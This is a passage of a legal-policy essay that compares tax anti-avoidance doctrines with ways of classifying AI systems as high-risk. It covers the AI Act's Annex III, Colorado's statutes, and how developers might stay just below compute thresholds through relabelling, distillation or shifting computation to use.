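### Do these rules reduce avoidance?

The reported cases show that authorities can defeat a scheme after finding it, but the cases are poor evidence of how well the law deters schemes. Liberty Global went ahead eight years after Congress codified the doctrine, with expert advice and sixteen versions of its plan. The surgeon in *Patel* formed his second insurance company when he knew that the IRS was examining similar ones. Both cases suggest that the threat was too weak to deter them. But a company that drops a scheme on its lawyer's advice does not appear in the reported cases, so they over-represent taxpayers who were willing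 to take the risk.

Comparing tax receipts before and after a country adopts a general anti-avoidance rule can also mislead, because governments often tighten other rules and increase audits at around the same time, and a change in the economy can move receipts more than any of these measures. A better comparison would follow companies that had much to gain from avoidance alongside similar companies that had little, and check whether the gap between them narrowed. Even then, a narrower gap could mean that companies had moved to avoidance researchers could not see.

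Cancelling the tax advantage may not be enough to deter avoidance. Suppose a scheme saves a company €1,000,000 and costs €100,000 in fees, and the company must repay the saving if the authorities detect and defeat the scheme. Ignoring interest, the scheme is worth trying unless the chance of repayment exceeds 90%. A penalty of 20% of the tax lowers that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 40% lowers it to about 64%. Few tax authorities could detect and defeat that many schemes. A GAAR without a penalty therefore leaves the taxpayer with little to lose, which may explain why Canada added a penalty to its own.

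### Why the taxpayer cannot use the same argument

Tax authorities can usually invoke substance over form against a taxpayer, but the taxpayer usually can't invoke it against them, because the taxpayer chose the form. If a company calls a payment to shareholders a purchase of their shares, the authorities may argue that it was really a dividend. But if the company calls it a dividend and later discovers that a purchase would have been taxed less, it normally has to accept the tax on the dividend.

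Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, defends this apparent unfairness in a reply to Weisbach, whose argument about gaps in rules had touched on it. Levmore compares anti-abuse rules to an airline that gives away the seat of a passenger who reaches the gate less than fifteen minutes before departure, but gives the passenger nothing when the aircraft is late. Customers accept this because an airline that owed them the same punctuality would need spare aircraft and would charge for them. Taxpayers might also like to choose the better of form and substance in hindsight, but everyone's tax rates would have to rise to pay for it, and Levmore doubts that the average taxpayer would think it worthwhile.

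One weakness of the comparison is that a passenger who dislikes an airline's terms can fly with another, while a taxpayer can't easily choose another state. Perhaps a better argument is that the taxpayer controls the form and knows all the facts when choosing it. If taxpayers could disown a form later, they would file under whichever label suited them and switch when a different one suited them better.

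That argument applies well to AI providers, because they write their own descriptions and could have written more accurate ones. An authority should be able to show that a "document organiser" is a hiring tool, but a provider that has sold a product as a certified hiring tool should not be able to drop the duties whenever they become inconvenient. Still, this asymmetry should not trap providers that make honest mistakes. The wristbands in *Diagramm Halbach* were not medical devices even though their sales material mentioned medical errors, and holding the seller to that description forever would not have helped any patient. A provider that overstated its category could be allowed to correct the record for the future, without recovering the benefits it had already gained from the label.

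Levmore also suggests a way to remove the advantage taxpayers get from acting after they have seen the rule. The state could fix a rule in advance but keep part of it secret until afterwards. For example, it might announce that investors must hold an asset for somewhere between three months and five years to qualify for a lower tax rate, then reveal the exact period after the tax year ends. Anyone who held the asset for five years would be sure to qualify. Similarly, the developer in Case D could not train a model to just below a compute threshold if it knew only the threshold's range. But this would be a strange way to treat companies that want to comply, and a developer facing heavy duties might stay well below the bottom of the range and give up a useful model.

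### Objections and replies

Taxpayers' representatives complain most about uncertainty. The law firm Davis Polk criticises the *Liberty Global* decision for giving little useful guidance and notes its tension with the Tax Court's decision. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which filed a brief in the case, wants courts to apply the doctrine narrowly and only when they clearly need it. Hani and Tebbs add that the IRS at first limited when its examiners could invoke the codified doctrine, but has recently relaxed those limits and used it in several prominent disputes. Tebbs helped write a brief on Liberty Global's side, but the complaint about changing enforcement still deserves attention, because a vague rule is much harder for taxpayers to work with when the agency can abandon its restraint without a change in the law.

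The usual reply to concerns about uncertainty is that most taxpayers are nowhere near the boundary. A firm that sells software for a profit can tell without a lawyer that its sales have economic substance. The uncertainty mainly affects those who approach the boundary deliberately. Liberty Global, which admitted that its steps had no purpose other than saving tax, was hardly taken by surprise.

This reply works well for extreme schemes but is weaker when the line is unclear and the penalty for crossing it is severe. Levmore gives the example of a motorist who faces a huge fine for driving at 56 miles an hour in a 55 zone. If the speedometer might be wrong, the motorist may drive at 45. An AI provider that feared losing a dispute over its category might likewise withdraw a harmless product. The British test addresses this by resolving reasonable disagreements in the taxpayer's favour, though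 this lets some clever schemes through. Levmore would add safe harbours, which are clearly defined arrangements that the authorities promise not to challenge.

A more serious objection is that judges are making tax law. In a democracy the legislature sets taxes, and a citizen who follows the enacted words seems entitled to the result. Eid warned that the majority's approach gave the government a "blank check" to attack transactions it disliked. She also pointed out that Congress sometimes wants form without substance. For example, it created a special type of company for exporters that could exist almost entirely on paper, and an appeals court refused to let the IRS ignore one merely because it had no real business.

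The majority could partly answer Eid by pointing out that Congress approved the doctrine in 2010. A House committee explained at the time that a system made only of rules cannot prescribe the right result for every transaction somebody might devise. But Congress also limited the doctrine to cases where it is relevant, and did not define "relevant".

Courts have usually presented the doctrines as tests of the taxpayer's facts that ignore the particular tax provision. Some judges consider the provision anyway, which makes the results look arbitrary. In *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, Choi (2019) proposes reconciling the doctrines with the text of statutes by treating them as presumptions about how to read tax statutes. A court would presume that a provision does not reward transactions without substance, and the taxpayer could rebut this by showing from the provision's text or purpose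 that it does. The exporters' companies would then be an ordinary case of a rebutted presumption.

Eid also describes economic substance as an aid to interpretation, but she would apply the doctrine only if the statutory text refers to economic reality or motive, whereas Choi would apply it unless the statute displaces it. Liberty Global would probably have lost under Choi's approach, because the company did not argue on appeal that Congress had wanted the deduction to work this way. Choi's approach seems the better model for AI law. A legislature could state in advance that it presumes a category covers systems with the same function under other names, so courts would no longer have to invent the presumption. The legislature would still have to specify the exceptions it wanted, such as the one for contained research.

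The remaining objection is to the reliance on motive. If two people carry out identical transactions but one thinks only about tax, it seems odd to tax them differently. Motive is also hard to prove, and a test of motive favors people who keep their plans out of their emails. The surgeon's assistant, for example, gave the IRS evidence that a more careful office would not have put in writing.

Australian law largely avoids the second difficulty by inferring purpose from observable facts, and the court in *Gregory* avoided both by setting motive aside. In *Patel*, the arrangement did not change the taxpayers' economic position, and that was enough to decide the point without asking about purpose. The emails made the court's decision easier to write but did not determine it. This suggests that a law against avoidance should depend mainly on what an arrangement changes and use motive, if at all,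 as supporting evidence.

### What carries over to AI categories

The step transaction doctrine is the easiest to apply to AI systems. The Tenth Circuit judged Project Soy as a whole because its steps made sense only together. An authority could treat the recruitment modules in Case C the same way, classifying them by the shortlist they produce together rather than by each module's modest description. Substance over form fits Case A just as well, since the tool's name doesn't change how it affects applicants.

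The purpose half of the American test works badly for AI regulation. A tax scheme that has no purpose except saving tax produces nothing of value, so little is lost when a court cancels it. But a company that redesigns an AI system only to escape regulation may make it safer. Suppose a provider removes the ranking function from its recruitment tool, purely to avoid the cost of high-risk status, and sells a program that only converts CVs into searchable text. This is the result the legislature wanted, and an authority that punished it would remove one of the best incentives the categories create. Regulators can adapt the other half of the test by checking whether the change meaningfully reduced the risk, apart from its effect on the legal category.

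A court in a tax case also needs a baseline, meaning the ordinary transaction it substitutes for the artificial one. In Gregory the baseline was a dividend, and in Liberty Global it was a sale without the three preparatory steps. In Case A, it is a CV-ranker sold under its own name. Case D is much harder, because no one can say which model the developer would otherwise have trained. That model might have used twice the compute or the same amount. Efficient training is also useful in itself, unlike the six-day Delaware company in Gregory, so an authority cannot simply disregard it and classify what remains.

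A court must also be able to identify the provision's purpose. This is fairly easy for the hiring category, which the legislature created to protect applicants from unfair or careless selection by software. The purpose of the compute threshold is open to dispute. If the threshold stands for capability, the model in Case D defeats its purpose. If the legislature chose an arithmetical line so that developers could know their duties before training, then staying below it is a choice the law allows. The dissenting judge in *Deans Knight* took a similar view of control. The AI Act's power to classify a model on other grounds supports the view that capability is the real concern, and it lets the Commission act without having to prove avoidance.

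Tax and AI regulation differ most in their remedies. When a tax authority defeats a scheme, it recalculates the tax as if the scheme had not existed and adds interest. The state ends up roughly where it would have been, even if litigation continues more than seven years after the transaction, as Liberty Global's did. An authority that reclassifies a hiring tool after seven years can fine its provider and impose duties from then on. It can't give rejected applicants the human review they missed, and it may not be able to find them if the provider kept no logs. Compensation would help some of them, but people who never learned that software had put their CV at the bottom of a list are unlikely to claim it. A general anti-avoidance rule can therefore achieve less on its own for AI than for tax, and an authority needs ways to identify mislabelled systems before they affect many people.

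## Lists of high-risk uses

Legislators try to classify most AI products before they go on sale, because reclassifying a hiring tool years later does little for the applicants it ranked last. They usually do this with a domain list, which names the uses that put a system in a higher risk category. How easily a developer can escape the list depends on what its entries name and how much a product must change to fall outside them.

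### How Annex III is built and updated

Annex III to the AI Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains a few specific uses, and the European Commission calls the list of uses exhaustive in its draft guidelines. A system that operates in one of these areas is not high-risk under the annex unless it has a listed use. Software that translates a staff handbook, for example, has to do with employment, but translating a handbook is not a listed use.

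Although the list is closed, individual entries can be open-ended. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons" and gives examples such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Commission does not treat these examples as complete, so a provider that admits its tool is for recruitment gains little by showing that it does something slightly different from filtering.

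The annex usually describes high-risk systems as "intended to be used" for a particular purpose. The main exception is remote biometric identification, which it lists as a type of system. But an exemption for systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity still depends on their intended use.

The Commission can add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 7 requires a new use to belong to one of the eight existing areas. The Commission could therefore add another employment use, but a ninth area would need a new law. The new use must also pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission has to quantify risk to make this comparison.

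Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider how widely such systems are used and what harm they have already caused. Actual use therefore matters when the Commission updates the list, even though providers classify their products by intended purpose. Updates can fill gaps in the list, but they do little to stop providers from relabelling their products. Hiring is already listed, and a provider that denies its tool is for hiring could just as easily deny that the tool falls under a new entry.

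### Colorado's consequential decisions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined high-risk systems by the decisions they affected. A system was high-risk if, once deployed, it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions were those that significantly affected someone's access to, or terms for, such things as jobs, loans, housing or health care. AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome. The developer's intention still mattered for some exemptions, including one for systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task.

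That law never took effect. Its start date slipped from February to June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A legal challenge by xAI, the developer of the Grok models, could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

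The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination and focuses on documentation, notices and human review. It covers automated decision-making technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. An output does this if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which discusses the same wording in an earlier proposal, describes this test as harder to meet than the old one, which only required an output to be capable of changing the outcome.

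It is hard to prove what an employer would have decided without the software. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) therefore proposes that officials presume an output such as a rank or score materially influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it beforehand, and the decision was consistent with it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that a knowledgeable recruiter had independently reviewed substantial other information.

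In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the presumption treats correlation as causation. It would apply even when a recruiter independently reached the same conclusion as the software. That is true, but the presumption only requires the employer to produce evidence, and the employer is the one with the records.

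Crenshaw also reports that an interim draft of 6 October kept the presumption and adopted the narrower of two proposed tests. Under this test, an output may count as trivial if other factors played a significantly larger role in the decision. The test reuses the phrase "substantial factor" from the repealed law, but with a stricter meaning.

California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, have a higher threshold. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A system is not covered if a reviewer understands its output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The same CV-ranker could therefore be covered in Colorado but not in California.

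### Purpose, operation and effect

A list can name a purpose, an operation or an effect. The purpose is what someone intends a system to do, such as select staff. The operation is what the software does with its inputs, such as profile people or match faces. The effect is what happens to a person, such as losing a job offer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly ties the legal treatment of AI agents to their domain, the external actions they take and whose rights those actions affect.

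The choice determines what a developer has to change to escape the list. Three possible entries for hiring software show the difference.

| The entry names | Possible wording | Main evidence | Cheapest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purpose | Software intended for selecting job applicants | The provider's documents and statements | Remove hiring from the sales material |
| An operation | Software that ranks or scores job applicants | The output when an inspector runs test files | Show the same judgement in another form |
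| An effect | Software that materially influences who gets a job | How recruiters reach their decisions | Have customers record that they decided independently |

A developer may be able to escape a category defined by a system's purpose by rewriting the brochure, but this wouldn't work if the category is defined by what the system does, because the program would still rank CVs. If the law mentions only ranks and scores, the developer might escape it by replacing them with green highlights. A drafter could cover this by listing any output that distinguishes applicants by their suitability.

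Each entry that names an operation also needs to name its context. An entry for all software that ranks people would include programs that rank tennis players, which is why the possible wording above mentions job applicants. Naming the context brings back a little of the dispute about purpose, but it is easier to establish whether a file is a job application than what a company intended.

The effect wording is the hardest to escape by redesigning the product, since green highlights influence a recruiter as much as numbers do. But the effect depends on the customer, and the provider has to classify its product before it has any customers. An effect wording also gives employers a reason to redescribe what they do, such as by adopting a policy that calls rankings "background information". Under Colorado's proposed presumption, such a policy would help employers little without evidence of real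 independent review.

The European Commission interprets the purposes listed in Annex III by considering what a system does and what effects it has. For example, a program that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications, because it then performs a narrow procedural task, but it is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, because it then helps determine who can get the job. A provider could call both products a "job description generator", but the difference would still be visible in their inputs.

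The Commission treats job advertisements similarly. A system that places an advertisement based on a website's content, without targeting particular people, falls outside the entry, but a system that profiles people to choose who sees the advertisement is always high-risk. These examples limit what a provider can gain by relabelling a system, but they help only after an authority has established that the system is for recruitment.

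Whether the Colorado law covers an employer depends on the software's effect on the decision. A developer, however, has to supply documents only if it marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology for such decisions. Most of these words refer to what the developer told its customers or agreed with them, so a developer could avoid duties that its customers cannot. "Configured" is the most useful exception, because it refers to the product itself.

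### Where to draw the line

Drafters also have to decide which products to put on each side of a line. In *An Efficiency Analysis of Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (2000), Weisbach argued that tax lines do less damage when they separate products that are poor substitutes for each other. If the state taxes only one of two nearly interchangeable products, buyers switch to the other. The state loses revenue, and the buyers get something they liked slightly less.

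The same reasoning can be applied to hiring software with some invented figures. Suppose high-risk status costs a provider €100 a year per customer. Customers would pay €10 less for green highlights than for a numbered ranking, and €400 less for a program that only makes CVs searchable. The provider will leave the category if

*cost of high-risk status* > *value customers lose from the substitute*

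If the high-risk category covers rankings but not highlights, the provider leaves it, giving up €10 per customer to save €100. With 1,000 customers, it avoids €100,000 in costs, its customers lose €10,000 worth of convenience, and the applicants gain nothing. If the category covers any evaluation of applicants but not making their CVs searchable, leaving it would mean giving up €400 per customer to save €100, so the provider keeps its ranking tool and complies.

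The argument needs one change for AI, because a redesign made only to escape a category can still make a product safer. For example, a hiring tool could withhold its ranking of applicants until a recruiter had recorded an independent decision. Customers might hardly mind the change, but it would protect applicants better. A line between close substitutes is therefore a problem mainly when the substitutes are about equally risky.

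A developer may avoid a list of high-risk uses by creating a product that did not exist when the list was written. In *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2017), Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod treat products as bundles of characteristics and let firms create new bundles in response to tax. In one of their examples, Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. Software is usually much cheaper to redesign than a truck, so a drafter who looks only at products already on the market will miss many ways to avoid the list.

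In an American customs case, Ford added a feature to its vans and then removed it. The United States charges a 2.5% duty on passenger vehicles and 25% on cargo vans. Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats and declared them passenger vehicles. After the vans cleared customs, Ford had the rear seats removed from many of them and sold those as cargo vans.

The trial court sided with Ford because the vans had the features of passenger vehicles when they arrived. In *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2019), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, reversed. The tariff heading covered vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the court held that this wording required it to consider the vans' intended use, including what Ford did after import. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle related government claims, without a finding of liability.

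Here, a test based only on physical features would have helped the importer, while considering intended use helped the authority. Tests based on intended use are therefore not always weak. In *Ford*, the court could infer the purpose from the company's removal of the seats, and marketing language could not change what the company had done.

### Lines that depend on the people involved

Some entries in Annex III depend on whom a system evaluates. Credit scoring is high-risk when it concerns "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies or other legal entities. If a florist applies for a €15,000 loan to buy a delivery van, the system that scores her is high-risk if she borrows as a private individual, but not if she has a company and the system assesses only the company's accounts.

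The category is less clear for sole traders, who run a business without a separate company. The European Commission states that sole traders are natural persons even in their business activities. But in the example that follows, it says that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A provider could therefore keep a system out of the category by offering a "business edition" that ignores household bills, even though the owner also lives on the business income.

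The Commission also excludes assessments of a company owner's creditworthiness when the owner backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. But if the company fails, the owner may have to repay the loan personally. The florist needs the same van in all these cases, and a small business can often choose among these forms of borrowing. This is a poor place for a line by Weisbach's test, although it spares purely corporate lending from rules meant to protect individuals.

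The treatment of freelancers raises a similar problem. The Commission reads the employment entry as covering a platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for customers. The Colorado law covers work that creates or may create an "employer-employee relationship", which seems to leave out genuine freelancers. A platform in Colorado therefore has a reason to call its workers contractors, beyond those that tax and labour law already provide.

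Drafters can close some of these gaps with a few words. Several entries in Annex III cover systems for use by public authorities "or on their behalf". According to the Commission, this wording stops a provider from escaping the category by selling only to the private firms that do an authority's work.

### Why legislators use lists

A list lets companies know in advance which uses count as high-risk. A maker of accounting software can read Annex III in a few minutes and see that most of its products are not listed. Authorities also save money, because they do not have to prove again in every case that automated hiring can harm people.

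Lists also let elected legislators decide which uses are risky enough to regulate. No calculation can establish whether unfair rejection for a job is worse than unfair rejection for a loan, or how much either matters compared with the cost of regulation. Gasiola and colleagues accept that even the method for measuring such risks is a political choice. Colorado's legislators removed legal services from the state's list in 2026, and people who disagree with that decision can see who made it and vote accordingly.

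A closed list will omit some equally risky uses, and anyone can read it to find out which. A drafter can reduce this problem by keeping the list of serious fields closed but defining the connection to each field broadly. The legislature would then decide that hiring matters, and a provider could not escape the category by calling its ranking something else.

### Cases A to D

The table applies three kinds of list to the test cases. The operation list is a hypothetical law covering software that ranks or scores job applicants.

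| Case | Purpose list (Annex III) | Operation list | Effect list (Colorado) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "document organiser" | Unclear | Covered | Covered if the ranking influences recruiters |
| B: general assistant | Covered because of the demonstrations | Unclear | Covered when an employer uses it as demonstrated |
| C: three modules | Scoring module covered | Scoring module covered | Probably all covered if used together |
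| D: model just below the threshold | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Case A shows why a drafter should be careful with harmless-sounding exemptions. Colorado excludes tools that people use solely to "summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, which could encourage a provider to call its product a document organiser. The exemption should not apply here, because this tool also ranks applicants. Software that compares CVs with a job advertisement looks "configured" for hiring, even if the provider says it never marketed the product for that use.

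The operation list is hard to apply to Case B because the assistant can rank almost anything on request. The entry "ranks job applicants" covers nearly every general assistant if it means that the software can do so when asked, but none of them if it means that ranking applicants is a built-in function. The sales demonstrations settle the question under Annex III. They also matter in Colorado, which exempts conversational technology only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the product for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids such use. The assistant in Case B has such a policy, but the demonstrations mean that it fails the first condition.

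The exemption also refers to what "a person" intends and does not mention the developer, so an employer that sets up the assistant to screen applicants may lose the exemption even if the developer never encouraged this. The developer would probably still have no duty to supply documents, since it had not sold the assistant for that use.

Case C is harder to split up under Colorado's law, which counts as a developer anyone who makes a component designed or marketed for use in a covered system. The company sells all three modules for use in sequence, so it could hardly claim ignorance of what they do together.

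None of the lists covers Case D, in which the developer has trained a general-purpose model. The model has no listed use until somebody builds a product on it or uses it to make a decision about a person. A longer list of uses would not change this. To regulate the model itself, a legislature has to refer to one of its properties, such as what it can do or how much computation went into training it.

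## Capability and compute thresholds

If a law classifies a model by its properties rather than its stated purpose, a developer cannot change the classification by calling the model a writing aid. The AI Act classifies the most powerful general-purpose models this way. California and New York do too, although they also consider the developer's size.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests, and a compute threshold depends on how many arithmetic operations were used to train it. Capability is closer to what legislators worry about, but compute is easier to establish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains why regulators use compute. Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders such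 as the firms that rent out chips can help check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold falls mainly on companies with the money to comply. Erben and colleagues call compute the best available proxy, though an imperfect one.

### The AI Act's test for systemic risk

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing the 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The number was reportedly a compromise between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, which opposing sides in the negotiations had demanded (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*).

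Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run, since it has to reserve the chips by then anyway. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it should keep monitoring the total, because later fine-tuning counts towards it.

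The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, for instance because its capabilities fall well short of the best. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Safety measures do not justify an exception, because the model still poses the risks they are meant to control. The Commission uses much the same reasoning when it refuses to lower a hiring tool's category for having a human reviewer.

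The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It may consider the model's capabilities and its reach, including the number of business users. The guidelines suggest that some models belong to the class without designation, because a model enters it as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. But at present only compute figures trigger the duty to notify, and the Commission still has to specify how to test for those capabilities. A developer below the threshold therefore has little reason to notify the Commission.

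The 10²⁵ threshold determines whether the developer has to prove that a model is weaker than the presumption implies or the Commission has to prove that it is stronger. Timing also favours developers below the threshold, because their duties start only when the Commission informs them that it has designated their model, while the duties for a model above the threshold start as soon as it crosses.

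### Counting to 10²⁵

For many language models, developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *P* is the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training run. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

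A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is just over it. The two models would probably be hard to tell apart.

A developer can also calculate the total from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose it trains the model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and achieves half that speed. The run reaches 9 × 10²⁴ operations after 21 days and crosses the threshold on the 24th day, so the developer can avoid the presumption by stopping a few days early.

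The guidelines accept any estimation method, as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. The margin is wider than the difference between the two models above, so an inspector who found the higher figure would have trouble showing that the developer had cheated.

The total also depends on which operations count. The European Commission generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training text and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges the weights of several models, it has to count the compute used to train each one. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the compute used to generate publicly accessible artificial text.

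### Why models may cluster below the line

When duties begin at a single number, some developers that would have gone slightly over it will stop just short. Economists call the resulting cluster "bunching". Suppose systemic-risk status begins at 10²⁵ operations and costs a developer €5 million, and each extra 10²⁴ operations adds €1 million to a model's value, net of training costs. A developer that had planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations saves €5 million by stopping just below the threshold and gives up only €2 million in value. A developer that had planned to use 2 × 10²⁵ would give up €10 million, so it trains the model as planned. On these figures, no developer trains a model with between 1 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and those that had planned to do so stop just below the threshold.

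The leading companies are unlikely to do this, because their best models use far more compute. Developers a little behind them are likely to be the most tempted. Outsiders would struggle to detect it because, as Erben and colleagues point out, most makers of reasoning models have not shared details of their training methods or how they allocate compute.

Bunching just below a compute threshold does little harm if the smaller models really are less capable. It becomes a problem when a developer stays under the threshold and makes up for the missing compute in ways that the law does not count.

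### Chips redesigned to fit an export limit

American export controls on chips show how quickly a company can respond to a technical threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was calculated from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles.

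Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within weeks, the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of the more powerful H100. A slower connection makes it harder to train a model on thousands of chips, but engineers can partly work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

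In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data exchange and based the controls on processing power alone. It also added a measure of processing power per square millimetre of chip, so that companies could not avoid the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a processing score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which made it well suited to running trained models.

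Nvidia's chips complied with the published limits, as the model in Case D does, so Nvidia did not have to misdescribe them. The original rule was particularly easy to avoid because it covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could reduce whichever feature its customers would miss less. A drafter who joins two conditions with "and" should check how easily a developer can avoid meeting each one.

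The 2023 rule was better, but it came a year later, and the chips Nvidia had already sold could not be recalled. AI models would be even harder to recall once a developer had published their weights. The comparison is imperfect, though. The export controls were meant to deny China powerful chips, so a chip with less processing power partly served their purpose, whereas a model trained with less compute serves the AI Act's purpose only if it is also less capable.

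### Three ways to gain capability without counted compute

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". The European Commission does not require the student's developer to count the compute used to train the parent. Hypothetical figures for Case D show how much compute this leaves out.

| Work | Operations | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a parent with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No |
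| Using the parent to write 1 trillion tokens of private training text | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Training a student with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

The counted total is 9.2 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, although the student model benefits from more than ten times as much computation. If the developer made the synthetic text public, the total would fall to 7.2 × 10²⁴.

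If the parent's training counted in full, a start-up that trained a tiny model on a few answers from a leading one would have to report an enormous total. As a compromise, the bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. The European guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. If a company distils its own covered model, the smaller version may therefore be covered too, but a different company's student model could still fall outside the rules.

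Developers can also move computation from training to use. Reasoning models often produce a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, which helps them with difficult problems. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ operations to write 500 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 50,000, but its training total stays the same. The training that teaches a model to reason does count toward that total, so developers cannot exclude all the computation behind reasoning. Erben and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the link between compute in the main training run and capability has weakened, partly because of this shift towards computation during use and partly because developers rely more on artificial data.

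A developer may also spread training over many devices, some of which it cannot inspect. Yew and colleagues suggest that this could make the total compute very hard to measure and give the developer a plausible excuse for not knowing it had crossed the threshold. Different companies can also share the work. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could use almost 10²⁵ more to improve it without becoming a provider. This rule spares thousands of small firms that make minor changes, but the amount it permits grows with the original model's training compute.

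### Keeping the number up to date

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated even if nobody tries to avoid it. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models start to cross it, and as training methods improve, capable models can stay below it. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

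Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act without reopening the whole law. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update.

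Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt many mid-range models from duties that may be unnecessary. It would also let the developer in Case D use ten times as much compute while staying below the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. That fits the Act's definition, which compares each model with the most advanced models of its time. But a developer cannot know before training how its model will rank a year later, so a pure ranking would lose one of the main advantages of using compute. An authority could instead announce a new threshold each year and apply it only to training runs that start afterwards.

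### Who chooses and runs capability tests

Testing a model directly avoids most of these accounting problems. A student model that performs as well as its teacher gets the same score, however little compute its developer counted. But nobody can run the tests until the model exists, and by then the developer has already paid to train it.

The result also depends on who selects the tests. A developer that wants to rebut the presumption submits its own benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's size and training methods, which makes it harder to rely on a few low scores. Having the authority choose the tests in advance would be a firmer solution. A proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also prepared for the Commission's research service, combines benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and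 general knowledge. It uses a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find what the scores have in common and to weight each test. The authority then picks a reference model, and that model's score becomes the threshold.

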